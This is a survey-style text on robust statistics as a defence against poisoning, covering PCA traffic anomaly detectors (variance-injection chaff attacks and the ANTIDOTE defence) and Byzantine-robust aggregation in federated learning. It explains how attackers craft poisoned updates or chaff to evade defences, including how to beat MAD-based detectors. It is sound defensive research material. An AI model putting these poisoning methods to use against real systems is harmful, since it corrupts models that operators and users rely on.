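# Robust estimators against poisoning, from anomaly detectors to Byzantine-robust federated learning

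## Estimating an average when some of the inputs are hostile

A robust estimator summarises a set of numbers with a value that stays close to most of them even when a few are badly wrong. A familiar example is the median, the middle value of the sorted list. Statisticians developed robust estimators to handle faulty measurements. Builders of learning systems later needed them because systems such as intrusion detectors and phone keyboards learn from inputs sent by strangers, some of whom may want the system to learn the wrong thing. Corrupting what a system learns from, whether its training data or the updates other computers send it, is called poisoning.

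Researchers first used robust estimators against poisoning in anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag data that don't fit. From about 2017, they also applied these estimators to distributed and federated learning, in which many computers train one model together. Both applications rely on averaging inputs, some of which may be hostile.

### A detector's centre and a server's update

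Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied one of the simplest detectors in wide use. It represents each object it watches, say a request to a web server, as a point $x$ with numerical coordinates. From $m$ training points it computes the mean, or centroid, $c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j x_j$, and it flags a new point when the distance $\|x - c\|$ exceeds a fixed radius $r$. (A standard mathematical device, the kernel function, lets the same two steps trace regions of complicated shape, so the method is less crude than it sounds.)

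Such a detector has to keep learning, because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the applications in use. If it stores a fixed number $m$ of points, each new point $x$ replaces an older point $x_{\text{old}}$ and shifts the centre $c$ by $(x - x_{\text{old}})/m$. Nobody checks the new points by hand, so anyone who can send requests can influence $c$. An attacker will use this to move $c$ towards a particular malicious request until that request falls inside the radius.

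Distributed learning spreads the training of one model over many machines. The model is a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. In round $t$ a server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $n$ clients. Client $i$ computes from its data a vector $V_i$, an estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server merges the $n$ vectors into one by an aggregation rule $F$ and takes a step of size $\gamma_t$ the opposite way:

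$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n).$$

Then the next round begins. In the systems of the time, $F$ was typically the average or some variant of it.

Federated learning runs this loop on data that never leave their owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the term with mobile phones in mind. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client trains the model on its own examples for a while and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving a client with $N_i$ examples the weight $N_i / \sum_j N_j$. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the cross-device form, where the clients are phones or sensors and typically 50 to 5,000 take part in a round, from the cross-silo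 form, where the clients are about 2 to 100 organisations. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta run production systems. For the cross-silo form, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) advises medical researchers whose patient records are spread across many health systems.

The server faces much the same estimation problem as the detector. Honest gradients scatter around the true gradient as ordinary requests scatter around a typical one, and both systems must estimate the centre of the honest inputs without labels showing which inputs are honest. The two settings have begun to overlap. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Villegas-Ch (2026) used federated averaging to train an anomaly detector for connected industrial and medical devices.

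### One hostile client controls the average

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all. The word comes from a 1982 paper on unreliable computers, which likened them to generals of a Byzantine army with traitors among them. Blanchard and colleagues proved in two lines that a single such client defeats every weighted average with fixed weights. Let $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to adopt. The attacker, as client $n$, sends

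$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad F = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i + \lambda_n V_n = U.$$

The plain average is the case $\lambda_i = 1/n$, and the same argument applies to weighting clients by their number of examples. Giving the hostile client a weight of zero would protect the server, but that requires knowing which client is hostile.

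An attacker must know what the other clients sent to make the average exactly $U$, but can ruin the model without knowing this, because a large enough vector in any direction outweighs the rest. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) point out in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that the required vector grows with the number of clients, which may make it detectable. To move an average over 1,000 clients by 1, the attacker must send a vector 1,000 away from the one an honest client would have sent.

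Discarding values far from the mean can fail to remove hostile inputs, because those inputs also shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation. Suppose we have five honest values, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2, and an attacker adds two values of 100. These could be seven measurements in a detector's training set, or one coordinate of seven client updates. The mean rises to $206/7 \approx 29.4$, which is far from every input. A common rule of thumb discards values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of the seven values is about 48, so the two hostile values are only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule keeps them.

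Statisticians call this masking, and a single outlier can cause it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length near 6.3, one of them mistyped as 63.1. The mistyped value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, because it has pulled the mean towards itself and increased the standard deviation.

Estimators that sort the values first can limit the effect of hostile inputs. In the list 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100, 100, the median is the fourth entry, 1.3. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. With two dropped from each end, it averages 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 and also gives 1.3. Both results would be the same if the attacker had sent a million instead of 100. The median also helps identify the hostile values. Rousseeuw and Hubert measure each value's distance from the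 median in units of 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The constant makes the unit match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Here that unit is about 0.3, and the hostile values are more than 300 units from the median.

The result is still 1.3, not 1.2. Both rules let the attacker shift the answer a little, because the two high values push the middle of the sorted list upwards. The median is also a less precise estimate than the mean when nobody attacks and the data are normally distributed.

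### Breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $m$ values it is $1/m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. For the median of seven values it is $4/7$. With three hostile values, the median is still an honest value or lies between honest ones, but with four this may not hold. The trimmed mean in the example removes any two extreme values but not a third, so its breakdown point is $3/7$.

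| Rule | Five honest values | With two values of 100 added | Hostile values needed to break it, out of seven | Breakdown point with very many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 29.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3 | the share dropped from each end |

Some statisticians quote the largest share of hostile inputs that an estimator can tolerate, which is $3/7$ for the median of seven values. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) describes both conventions, which agree once the sample is large.

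No sensible rule can have a breakdown point above one half. If half of the inputs cluster around 1 and the other half around 100, the numbers alone are not enough to tell which cluster is honest. A rule that always answers zero escapes this limit because it never breaks down. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, explain that statisticians exclude such rules by requiring equivariance, meaning that when all the data shift or stretch, the estimate shifts or stretches with them. They also object that the breakdown point does not guarantee accuracy. It only shows when the error stays finite, and a finite error can be large enough to ruin a model.

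Lecué and Lerasle, following the usual account, trace robust statistics to three people. John Tukey asked how standard methods behave when data deviate slightly from the normal distribution, Peter Huber in 1964 analysed samples containing a share of gross errors, and Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits a 1967 paper by Joseph Hodges on "tolerance of extreme values" as his inspiration, and names a 1983 paper by David Donoho and Huber as a standard reference. The finite-sample definition of the breakdown point takes the worst case over all values the corrupted inputs could have, so it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents such as a misplaced decimal point.

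### What the attacker knows

Both literatures assume a well-informed attacker. Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Their attacker knows the algorithm and also the trained model at every moment, because someone who listens to the same traffic can learn roughly the same centre. The attacker can add points to the stream but cannot alter or delete anyone else's.

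In the threat model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest clients send, and they can collude. Assuming that attackers know the model is reasonable in federated learning, because the server sends it to every client. Assuming that they also know the other clients' updates is much stronger, and few real attackers could obtain them, but the assumption remains standard. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a robust aggregation rule, assumes full knowledge and collusion by any number $f$ of Byzantine clients below $n/2$. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) allows up to half of the clients to send arbitrary weights, either to degrade the model or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. It also considers a dishonest server, whereas Blanchard and colleagues assume the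 server is reliable.

Collusion matters because rules that compare inputs treat agreement as a sign of honesty. Blanchard and colleagues describe a server that adopts the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That rule withstands one Byzantine client but not two. One client can send a distant vector that shifts the average of the whole group, and the other can send that shifted average, which the server then adopts.

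Avent and colleagues list weaker attackers, such as a phone that takes part in only one round, or a participant that can alter its training data but not the update computed from it. A defence that works against the full Byzantine attacker also works against these and against clients that are merely broken, which is the main argument for assuming such a strong attacker. But this assumption may rule out methods that would be good enough in practice.

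### Many points in few dimensions, few updates in many

A detector often has many data points, each with a modest number of coordinates. Classical robust statistics developed around this kind of data. The minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the most tightly clustered subset of the data, requires more points than dimensions, and Rousseeuw and Hubert advise at least five times as many.

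A server in federated learning has the proportions reversed, often with tens or hundreds of updates and millions of coordinates. Even a very large deployment is far from the classical regime. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set a target of 6,500 clients per round for the language models in Google's phone keyboard, which have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, yet even the smallest has about 370 coordinates for every update.

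High dimension can also lower the breakdown point. Hampel recalls the surprise when Ricardo Maronna showed in 1976 that, for a broad class of well-behaved equivariant estimators, it cannot exceed roughly $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions. For a neural network, that is effectively no tolerance. Statisticians found estimators that escape the bound, but their constructions are awkward. Hampel preferred to give up exact equivariance. The coordinate-wise median does this by taking the median of each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes, but its breakdown point stays at one half. It became one of the main aggregation rules. Krum instead uses distances between whole vectors and outputs the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

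Past data also helps a federated server less than it helps a detector. A detector's clean history dilutes new poison for as long as the detector retains it. A server receives new vectors in each of several hundred to several thousand rounds, and the honest gradient changes as the model does, so the last round's centre is a poor guide to the current one. In cross-device federated learning, the server can also seldom build up a record of a client's behaviour, because a given phone will probably take part only once.

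Finally, a detector's operator can go back and read a suspicious request, but a federated server never receives the examples behind an update, and sometimes it doesn't receive the individual update either. Xu and colleagues trained two of their keyboard models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' vectors. The server cannot compute a median from that sum because a median requires the individual values.

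## Robust estimators in poisoned anomaly detectors

In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed an anomaly detector for Internet backbones. Within five years, other researchers had poisoned it and then repaired it with robust statistics.

### Normal traffic as a subspace

A backbone network carries traffic between a dozen or so access points. All traffic that enters at one point and leaves at another forms a flow. Each flow crosses several links and shares each link with many other flows. Operators routinely record only the total traffic on each link, so a sudden surge in one flow can go unnoticed. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, can cause such a surge.

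The detector therefore uses all the links together. Let $y$ be the vector of traffic volumes on every link during one ten-minute interval, minus their averages. A week supplies 1,008 such vectors, and the networks in the study had 41 or 49 links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these points have the greatest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining variance, and so on. Because traffic on most links follows the same daily rhythm, three or four directions accounted for the vast majority of the variance. Lakhina and colleagues took the first four as the normal subspace. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions, each measurement splits into two parts:

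$$y = VV^\top y + \tilde y, \qquad \tilde y = (I - VV^\top)\,y.$$

The first part is the traffic the model explains, and $\tilde y$ is the residual. The detector flags an interval when $\|\tilde y\|$ exceeds a threshold $q$. A formula called the Q-statistic sets $q$ from the variance outside the normal subspace, assuming traffic is normally distributed. In one week of data from Sprint's European network, the detector caught all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 ordinary intervals. On Abilene, a backbone linking American universities, it caught five of six and raised ten false alarms in 1,002 ordinary intervals.

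The same paper gives a condition that shows where the detector is weak. Suppose an attack adds traffic of size $b$ in the unit direction $u$, which depends on the links its flow crosses. If the ordinary traffic at that moment has a residual no larger than $q$, the detector is certain to flag the attack when

$$b\,\|(I - VV^\top)\,u\| > 2q.$$

The factor after $b$ measures how much of the attack's direction lies outside the normal subspace. The smaller it is, the larger an attack can be and still go undetected. Lakhina and colleagues pointed out that the normal subspace aligns more closely with the flows that have the most variance, so anomalies in those flows are harder to detect. They were describing ordinary differences in variance between flows, but an attacker can create variance deliberately.

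### Turning the subspace with extra traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, considered an attacker who controls one access point and plans a denial-of-service attack for the following week. During the training week, the attacker sends useless traffic, called chaff, along the flow that the attack will use. The attacker varies the amount of chaff, which raises the flow's variance and turns the normal subspace towards that flow.

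Suppose a PCA detector keeps only one direction, and ordinary traffic has a standard deviation of 10 along its main direction and 2 along the direction of the target flow. PCA picks the main direction. An attacker then adds 50 units of chaff to the target flow in a random tenth of the intervals. This adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 50^2 = 225$ to the variance along the target direction, raising the standard deviation from 2 to about 15. PCA now picks the target direction, so a later attack along it leaves no residual.

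On real data from Abilene, the subspace turned only part of the way, but the detector still missed many more attacks. It missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data and 24% when chaff raised the average traffic on the poisoned links by 10%. Raising traffic by 4% was enough to double the original miss rate. These figures come from a scheme that adds chaff only when traffic at the entry link is above average, and adds more the higher the traffic is. A simpler scheme, which randomly adds either a fixed amount or nothing, worked less well. Including more directions in the normal subspace did not protect the detector.

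*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study by the same group, trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic and simulated an attack on each of 144 flows in every five-minute interval of the next week. Poisoning that added 10% more traffic raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%, and an attacker could also try again after a failure. With 20% more, the detector was close to random guessing on missed attacks and false alarms combined.

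Rubinstein and colleagues also gave one hypothetical attacker knowledge of all network traffic, including future traffic. This attacker evaded detection 38% of the time with 10% chaff and over 90% with 30%. The researchers considered such knowledge unrealistic and used it to find the limits of the attack. Under their simplifying assumptions, even this attacker did best by adding chaff only along the target flow, the part of the network that a much weaker attacker might also control.

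Variance can mislead the detector even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, describe a brief but drastic event on Geant, a European research backbone, that PCA largely failed to detect because the event had distorted the normal subspace. This is masking, as when the two values of 100 inflated the standard deviation, except that here the outlier changes the direction of the subspace. They recommended removing large anomalies before applying PCA, which requires another way to find them.

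### ANTIDOTE replaces the variance

The 2009 defence, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the idea of a normal subspace but changes how the detector estimates it. It first replaces the mean of the data with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \|y_j - \mu\|.$$

Next, it measures the spread along each direction by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. The MAD, which exposed the two values of 100 earlier, is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median.

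In the invented example, nine tenths of the values along the target flow are still ordinary traffic, so the MAD there rises only from 2 to about 2.3. Along the main direction, it remains about 10. A detector that chooses the direction with the largest MAD therefore keeps the main direction, even if the chaff is made ten times larger.

PCA can compute its directions exactly with standard matrix methods, but no comparable method finds the direction with the largest MAD. ANTIDOTE approximates that direction with PCA-GRID, an algorithm Christophe Croux and colleagues developed in robust statistics. The algorithm takes its best direction so far and one coordinate axis, tries evenly spaced angles in the plane they span, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It does this for each axis in turn, then repeats the process over a narrower range of angles. After choosing a direction, it removes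 the data's component along that direction and searches for the next.

The last change is to the threshold. A robust subspace doesn't fit outliers, so their full size shows up in the residuals. The Q-statistic greatly underestimated the spread of these residuals, which would set the threshold too low and cause false alarms. Rubinstein and colleagues instead fitted a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, to the squared residuals $\|\tilde y\|^2$. They estimated its centre with the median and its width with the MAD, so a few enormous residuals cannot push the threshold up. The detector flags whatever exceeds a chosen high quantile of the fitted distribution.

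Most of this came directly from statistics. Rubinstein and colleagues cite a result by Li and Chen that an estimator of this kind has the same breakdown point as its measure of spread, which is one half for the MAD. They tried several robust versions of PCA and chose PCA-GRID because it resisted their own attacks best. Their contribution was to adapt it to anomaly detection and add the new threshold.

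On clean data, ANTIDOTE's rates of missed attacks and false alarms did not differ significantly from those of PCA. Under poisoning it did far better on both, and its advantage grew with the amount of chaff. It also rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly every flow in the network. The clean-data result matters because the MAD measures spread less precisely than the standard deviation when data are normally distributed. This loss of precision may be small here because traffic already contains many outliers.

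### Letting slices of time vote

Another approach is to clean the training data and leave the detector unchanged. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues did this for detectors that learn what the contents of ordinary network packets look like. If the training data contains an attack, such a detector learns to treat the attack as normal and misses it from then on.

Their method divides the training period into slices of a few hours and trains a separate small model on each. Every model classifies every packet in a second dataset, or in the same data if the operator has stored it. A packet's score is the share of models that label it abnormal, optionally weighted by how many packets each model was trained on. The method trains a model of abnormal traffic on the packets that score above a threshold $\tau$, and trains the final detector on the rest.

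An attack that occurs during a few hours can corrupt only the models for those hours. Suppose it corrupts a share $p$ of all the models and the rest recognise it. With equal weights its score is $1-p$, so the method removes it if $1-p > \tau$. With a low $\tau$, the method tolerates more corrupted models but also discards more unusual legitimate traffic.

Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic from three servers. They used 300 hours for the small models, 100 for the final detector and 100 for testing, in three-hour slices. The attacks were several known exploits against forum software. The table shows the results for two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl.

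| Detector | Server | Attacks caught, before and after cleaning | False alarms, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% → 76.8% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2% → 86.5% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

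These figures somewhat overstate performance, because $\tau$ was chosen to maximise detection. The test data also covered few kinds of attack, with between 70 and 99 attack packets per server. Still, Anagram went from catching none of the attacks to catching all of them, with only a small increase in false alarms. With signatures of known attacks added instead, it caught no more than about 20%. Payl's false alarms fell sharply on the third server because cleaning removed a bad profile for packets of one particular length from its original model.

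### Poison that is common or close to normal

Both defences work best when poison is rare and lies far from normal data. Cretu and colleagues argued that, over a long enough period, any specific attack is rare compared with legitimate traffic and clusters in time. The two exceptions they named were floods from many computers at once and the rapid spread of a worm. They also warned that a longer training period is more likely to contain attacks, although their method needs long periods to work.

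They then tested what happens when the condition fails by placing one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. Their remedy was for several sites to exchange models of the abnormal traffic they had removed, since an attacker would struggle to poison every site at once. In one version, a match with any one site's model is enough to remove a packet. That helps against an outside attacker, but a dishonest site could use it to remove ordinary traffic from the others' training data.

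With ANTIDOTE, it is hard to say how much of the data is poisoned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), written by five of ANTIDOTE's eight developers, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One inserts a few data points with any content, like a spammer who sends messages to a filter that learns from them. This can be very effective. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein raised a spam filter's false alarms to 40% by making 1% of its training messages hostile. (The group defended that filter differently, by rejecting messages that measurably reduced its accuracy.) The other kind can alter any or all of the data points, but each only to a limited degree. Huang and colleagues put the attacker on the PCA detector in this second group, because each measurement combines the attacker's chaff with everyone else's traffic.

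A breakdown point counts corrupted data points, so it guarantees little against an attacker who can slightly alter most of them. Huang and colleagues describe robust statistics as assuming that most of the data come from a well-behaved source. But the random scheme from 2008 adds chaff in about half of all intervals, and the more effective scheme adds it whenever traffic is above average. If the attacker in the invented example adds 20 units in half of the intervals instead of 50 in a tenth, the median falls midway between the two groups of values, each about 10 away, and the MAD along the target flow rises to about 15. That exceeds the 10 along the main direction, so the robust detector also turns towards the target. The attack requires twice as much chaff on average, but no single interval looks as unusual as before.

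Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the operator uses PCA, and designed their attacks to increase variance, the quantity that PCA uses. Their results therefore show how well ANTIDOTE withstands attacks designed for PCA. An attacker who knew that the operator had switched to the MAD would have reason to spread chaff more evenly, as in the last example.

Poison can also lie close to normal data. Chaff that arrives when a link is already busy looks like a slightly larger peak in ordinary traffic, and an attacker who builds it up over several weeks can keep each week's addition small. Cretu and colleagues encountered a related problem with Payl, which compares the frequencies of bytes in packets. Some attacks had byte frequencies close to those of the server's legitimate packets, and Payl still missed them after cleaning. They concluded that cleaning was necessary but not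 sufficient, because the small models that vote on a packet can detect only what the underlying detector can distinguish.

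## How fault tolerance and robust statistics met in distributed learning around 2017

ANTIDOTE took its estimators from statistics and cited the sources. The history of aggregation rules for distributed learning is more complicated. Specialists in distributed computing, robust statistics and computer security all came to work on the problem in the years up to 2017, and their reference lists partly show who had read whom.

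### Agreement among unreliable computers

Byzantine clients take their name from a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how a group of computers can agree on a value when some of them send arbitrary messages. They can do so only if fewer than a third are faulty, and Lamport showed in *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (1983) that the same limit applies to an easier version of the problem. Much of the difficulty arises because a faulty computer can send different values to different recipients. A federated server avoids this by collecting one vector from each client and deciding alone, so an aggregation rule may be able to tolerate faults in almost half of the clients.

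The standard protection against such faults is replication, in which several computers do the same work and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues explain that this suits machine learning badly. Distributing the work achieves nothing if every client repeats every calculation. If the clients instead split the work and only vote on the update, they cannot check that anyone computed it from real data.

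Approximate agreement, a relaxed version of the problem, is closer to what a server needs. As Ghinea and Liu-Zhang define it in *SoK: Approximate Agreement* (2026), the honest computers must finish with values that are close together and within the range of the honest inputs. *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2018) lists clock synchronisation and gathering robots in one place among the uses of approximate agreement.

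Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues gave a method in 1986. Each computer drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest of the values it has received, and averages values from the rest. Suppose there are four computers, one of them Byzantine, and the honest ones start with 1, 2 and 6. The Byzantine computer sends −100 to the first, 100 to the second and 2 to the third:

| Computer | Values it sees | After dropping one from each end | New value |
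|---|---|---|---|
| First | −100, 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1, 2, 6, 100 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| Third | 1, 2, 2, 6 | 2, 2 | 2 |

The honest values were 5 apart and are now 2.5 apart. With four computers and one fault, every further round at least halves the gap.

The trimming works because it removes any Byzantine value larger than every honest value. If such a value remained, the $f$ values dropped from the top would be at least as large, so they would be Byzantine too, and there would be $f+1$ Byzantine values instead of $f$. The same argument applies to Byzantine values smaller than every honest value.

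This is the trimmed mean, used three decades before it became an aggregation rule. But approximate agreement requires less of the trimmed mean than statistical estimation does. If the honest inputs are 1, 2 and 6, agreeing on 6 is acceptable, even though 6 is a poor estimate of their mean. A server that trains a model needs an estimate whose error shrinks as the honest clients collect more data.

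### The cost of many dimensions

Agreement on vectors is much harder. Vaidya and Garg require the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose three computers propose the corners of a triangle, and any one of them may be Byzantine. The output must lie on the edge between the two honest corners, whichever those are, and no point lies on all three edges. A fourth computer is therefore necessary. In $d$ dimensions, exact agreement between computers that all exchange messages requires

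$$n \ge \max\big(3f+1,\ (d+1)f+1\big).$$

For the smallest of Google's keyboard models, with 2.4 million parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine client in this sense would require more than 2.4 million clients. Trimming or taking the median coordinate by coordinate avoids this requirement, but the result can fall outside the convex hull. For example, the coordinate-wise median of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0,0)$, which is not a weighted average of the three.

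Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy independently worked out a many-dimensional form of approximate agreement in 2013. Blanchard and colleagues considered it for machine learning and gave two reasons for rejecting it. It assumes that at least $f+1$ honest clients propose the same vector, which would mean a lot of duplicated work. It also requires each participant to do computation that grows as $n^d$. That is practical for robots meeting in two or three dimensions, but with ten clients and only a hundred parameters it takes on the order of $10^{100}$ steps. Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, needs on the order of $n^2(d + \log n)$ steps, or about ten thousand in this case.

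In 2016, Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya studied a problem closer to machine learning, in which each computer has its own cost function and together they look for the input that minimises the average cost of the honest computers. No algorithm can guarantee this, because the honest computers don't know which of the others are faulty. Su and Vaidya therefore aimed to minimise some weighted average of the honest costs, with as many non-zero weights as possible. Blanchard and colleagues called this an important step towards Byzantine-tolerant learning, but noted that it handled only one parameter. A companion paper by Su and Vaidya handled several dimensions by repeating approximate agreement, but only for a finite set of possible answers, whereas model parameters vary continuously.

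Agreement becomes necessary again when there is no server. For that setting, *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) combines agreement with the geometric median, an estimator from robust statistics that others had already used as an aggregation rule.

### A median of many machines' estimates

The geometric median of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to them. ANTIDOTE used the same estimator, also called the spatial median. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so more distant vectors pull on it harder. Every vector pulls equally on the geometric median, however far away it is, so a few distant vectors cannot outweigh the rest.

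Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, sped up robust statistics on large datasets by dividing the data evenly among $n$ machines, running an existing robust method on each, and taking the geometric median of the $n$ answers. Their approach was meant to handle "possibly malicious" outliers as well as machines that crash, respond late or garble a message.

Averaging the machines' answers would undo much of the robustness. If each of $n$ machines runs a method with breakdown point $\lambda$, an attacker who concentrates the corrupted data on one machine needs only $\lambda/n$ of all the data to ruin that machine's answer, and with it the average. Feng and colleagues proved that combining the answers with the geometric median gives a breakdown point of at least $\lambda/2$, because the attacker has to ruin the answers of about half the machines. With 100 machines, 1,000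 data points on each and $\lambda = 1/2$, about 500 corrupted points can defeat the average, but defeating the geometric median takes about 25,000.

The guarantee on accuracy is more modest. If each working machine has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the truth by more than some distance, the combined answer is very likely to be within 1.04 times that distance of the truth. This protects well against failures, but the bound is no better than the accuracy of one machine. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, criticised the result because, with $N$ data points per machine, the proven error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ however many machines take part.

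The machines also communicate only once, so each needs enough data to estimate the whole model by itself. A phone rarely has that much.

### Averaging in groups before taking the median

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied the geometric median to gradients in every round of training, with federated learning explicitly in mind. Before training, the server divides the $n$ clients into $k$ equal groups. In each round it does the following:

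1. It averages the gradients within each group.
2. It takes the geometric median of the $k$ group averages.
3. It updates the model with the result.

This is the plain average when there is one group and the geometric median of all the gradients when there are $n$ groups. Statisticians call the general idea median-of-means, and Yin and colleagues trace it to work from the 1980s.

The proof rests on a short geometric argument. Let $z_1, \dots, z_k$ be the errors of the group averages, so that a perfect average would be at 0, and suppose that $s$ of them are no longer than $r$. For any point $z$, the triangle inequality gives $\|z - z_j\| \ge \|z_j\| + \|z\| - 2r$ for these $s$ groups and $\|z - z_j\| \ge \|z_j\| - \|z\|$ for the others. Adding them up,

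$$\sum_j \|z - z_j\| \;\ge\; \sum_j \|z_j\| + (2s - k)\|z\| - 2sr.$$

If $z$ is the geometric median, the left side is at most $\sum_j \|z_j\|$, the total distance from 0. So $(2s-k)\|z\| \le 2sr$. When at most a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the groups are bad, this becomes

$$\|z\| \le C_\alpha\, r, \qquad C_\alpha = \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

This bound holds wherever the bad groups are. $C_\alpha$ is 3 when a quarter of the groups are bad and 6 when 40% are, and it grows without limit as the bad share approaches one half.

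Averaging within groups makes $r$ smaller. A group has $n/k$ clients and therefore $nN/k$ data points, so the error of its average is on the order of $\sqrt{dk/(nN)}$. Fewer groups mean less noise, but $f$ Byzantine clients can spoil up to $f$ groups, so $k$ must exceed $2f$. Setting $k$ a little above $2f$ leads to a final error in the model's parameters on the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{df}{nN}},\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{nN}}\right\}.$$

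The second term is the best possible error when every client is honest. The Byzantine clients therefore multiply the error by at most about $\sqrt{f}$.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine and the server forms 25 groups of 40. Ignoring constants, the bound is $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times the error of a plain average when all clients are honest. Without grouping, it would be $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times that error. Chen and colleagues warn that this difference may come from their method of proof, and the geometric median of all 1,000 gradients may well do better than its bound.

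However, grouping lowers the breakdown point. In the same example, 13 Byzantine clients in 13 different groups control a majority of the group averages, so 1.3% of the clients can move the model arbitrarily far. An ungrouped geometric median would tolerate almost half the clients being Byzantine. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows $f$ and chooses $k$ accordingly, but an operator who underestimates $f$ loses the guarantee.

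Adding clients also doesn't help if the Byzantine share stays the same, because with $f = \varepsilon n$ the first term becomes $\sqrt{d\varepsilon/N}$, which doesn't depend on $n$. Yin and colleagues later showed that the best achievable dependence on the share is $\varepsilon$ rather than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a tenfold difference when 1% of clients are Byzantine.

The server can compute the geometric median only approximately, and the resulting error can grow with the longest vector in the set, so Chen and colleagues first discard group averages above a certain length. Byzantine clients can also choose their messages based on everything that happened in earlier rounds, which makes the rounds depend on one another in unknown ways. To handle this, they prove that the aggregate is close to the true gradient for all parameter values at once, including those towards which an attacker might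 steer the model.

Under these conditions, training converges quickly. In the linear regression example, the distance to the right answer shrinks by about 7% per round until it reaches the error floor, so about 100 rounds reduce a large initial error a thousandfold. But the theorem requires a strongly convex error function, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the error functions of neural networks don't have this shape. It also requires each group to have more data points than the model has parameters.

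### Who cited whom

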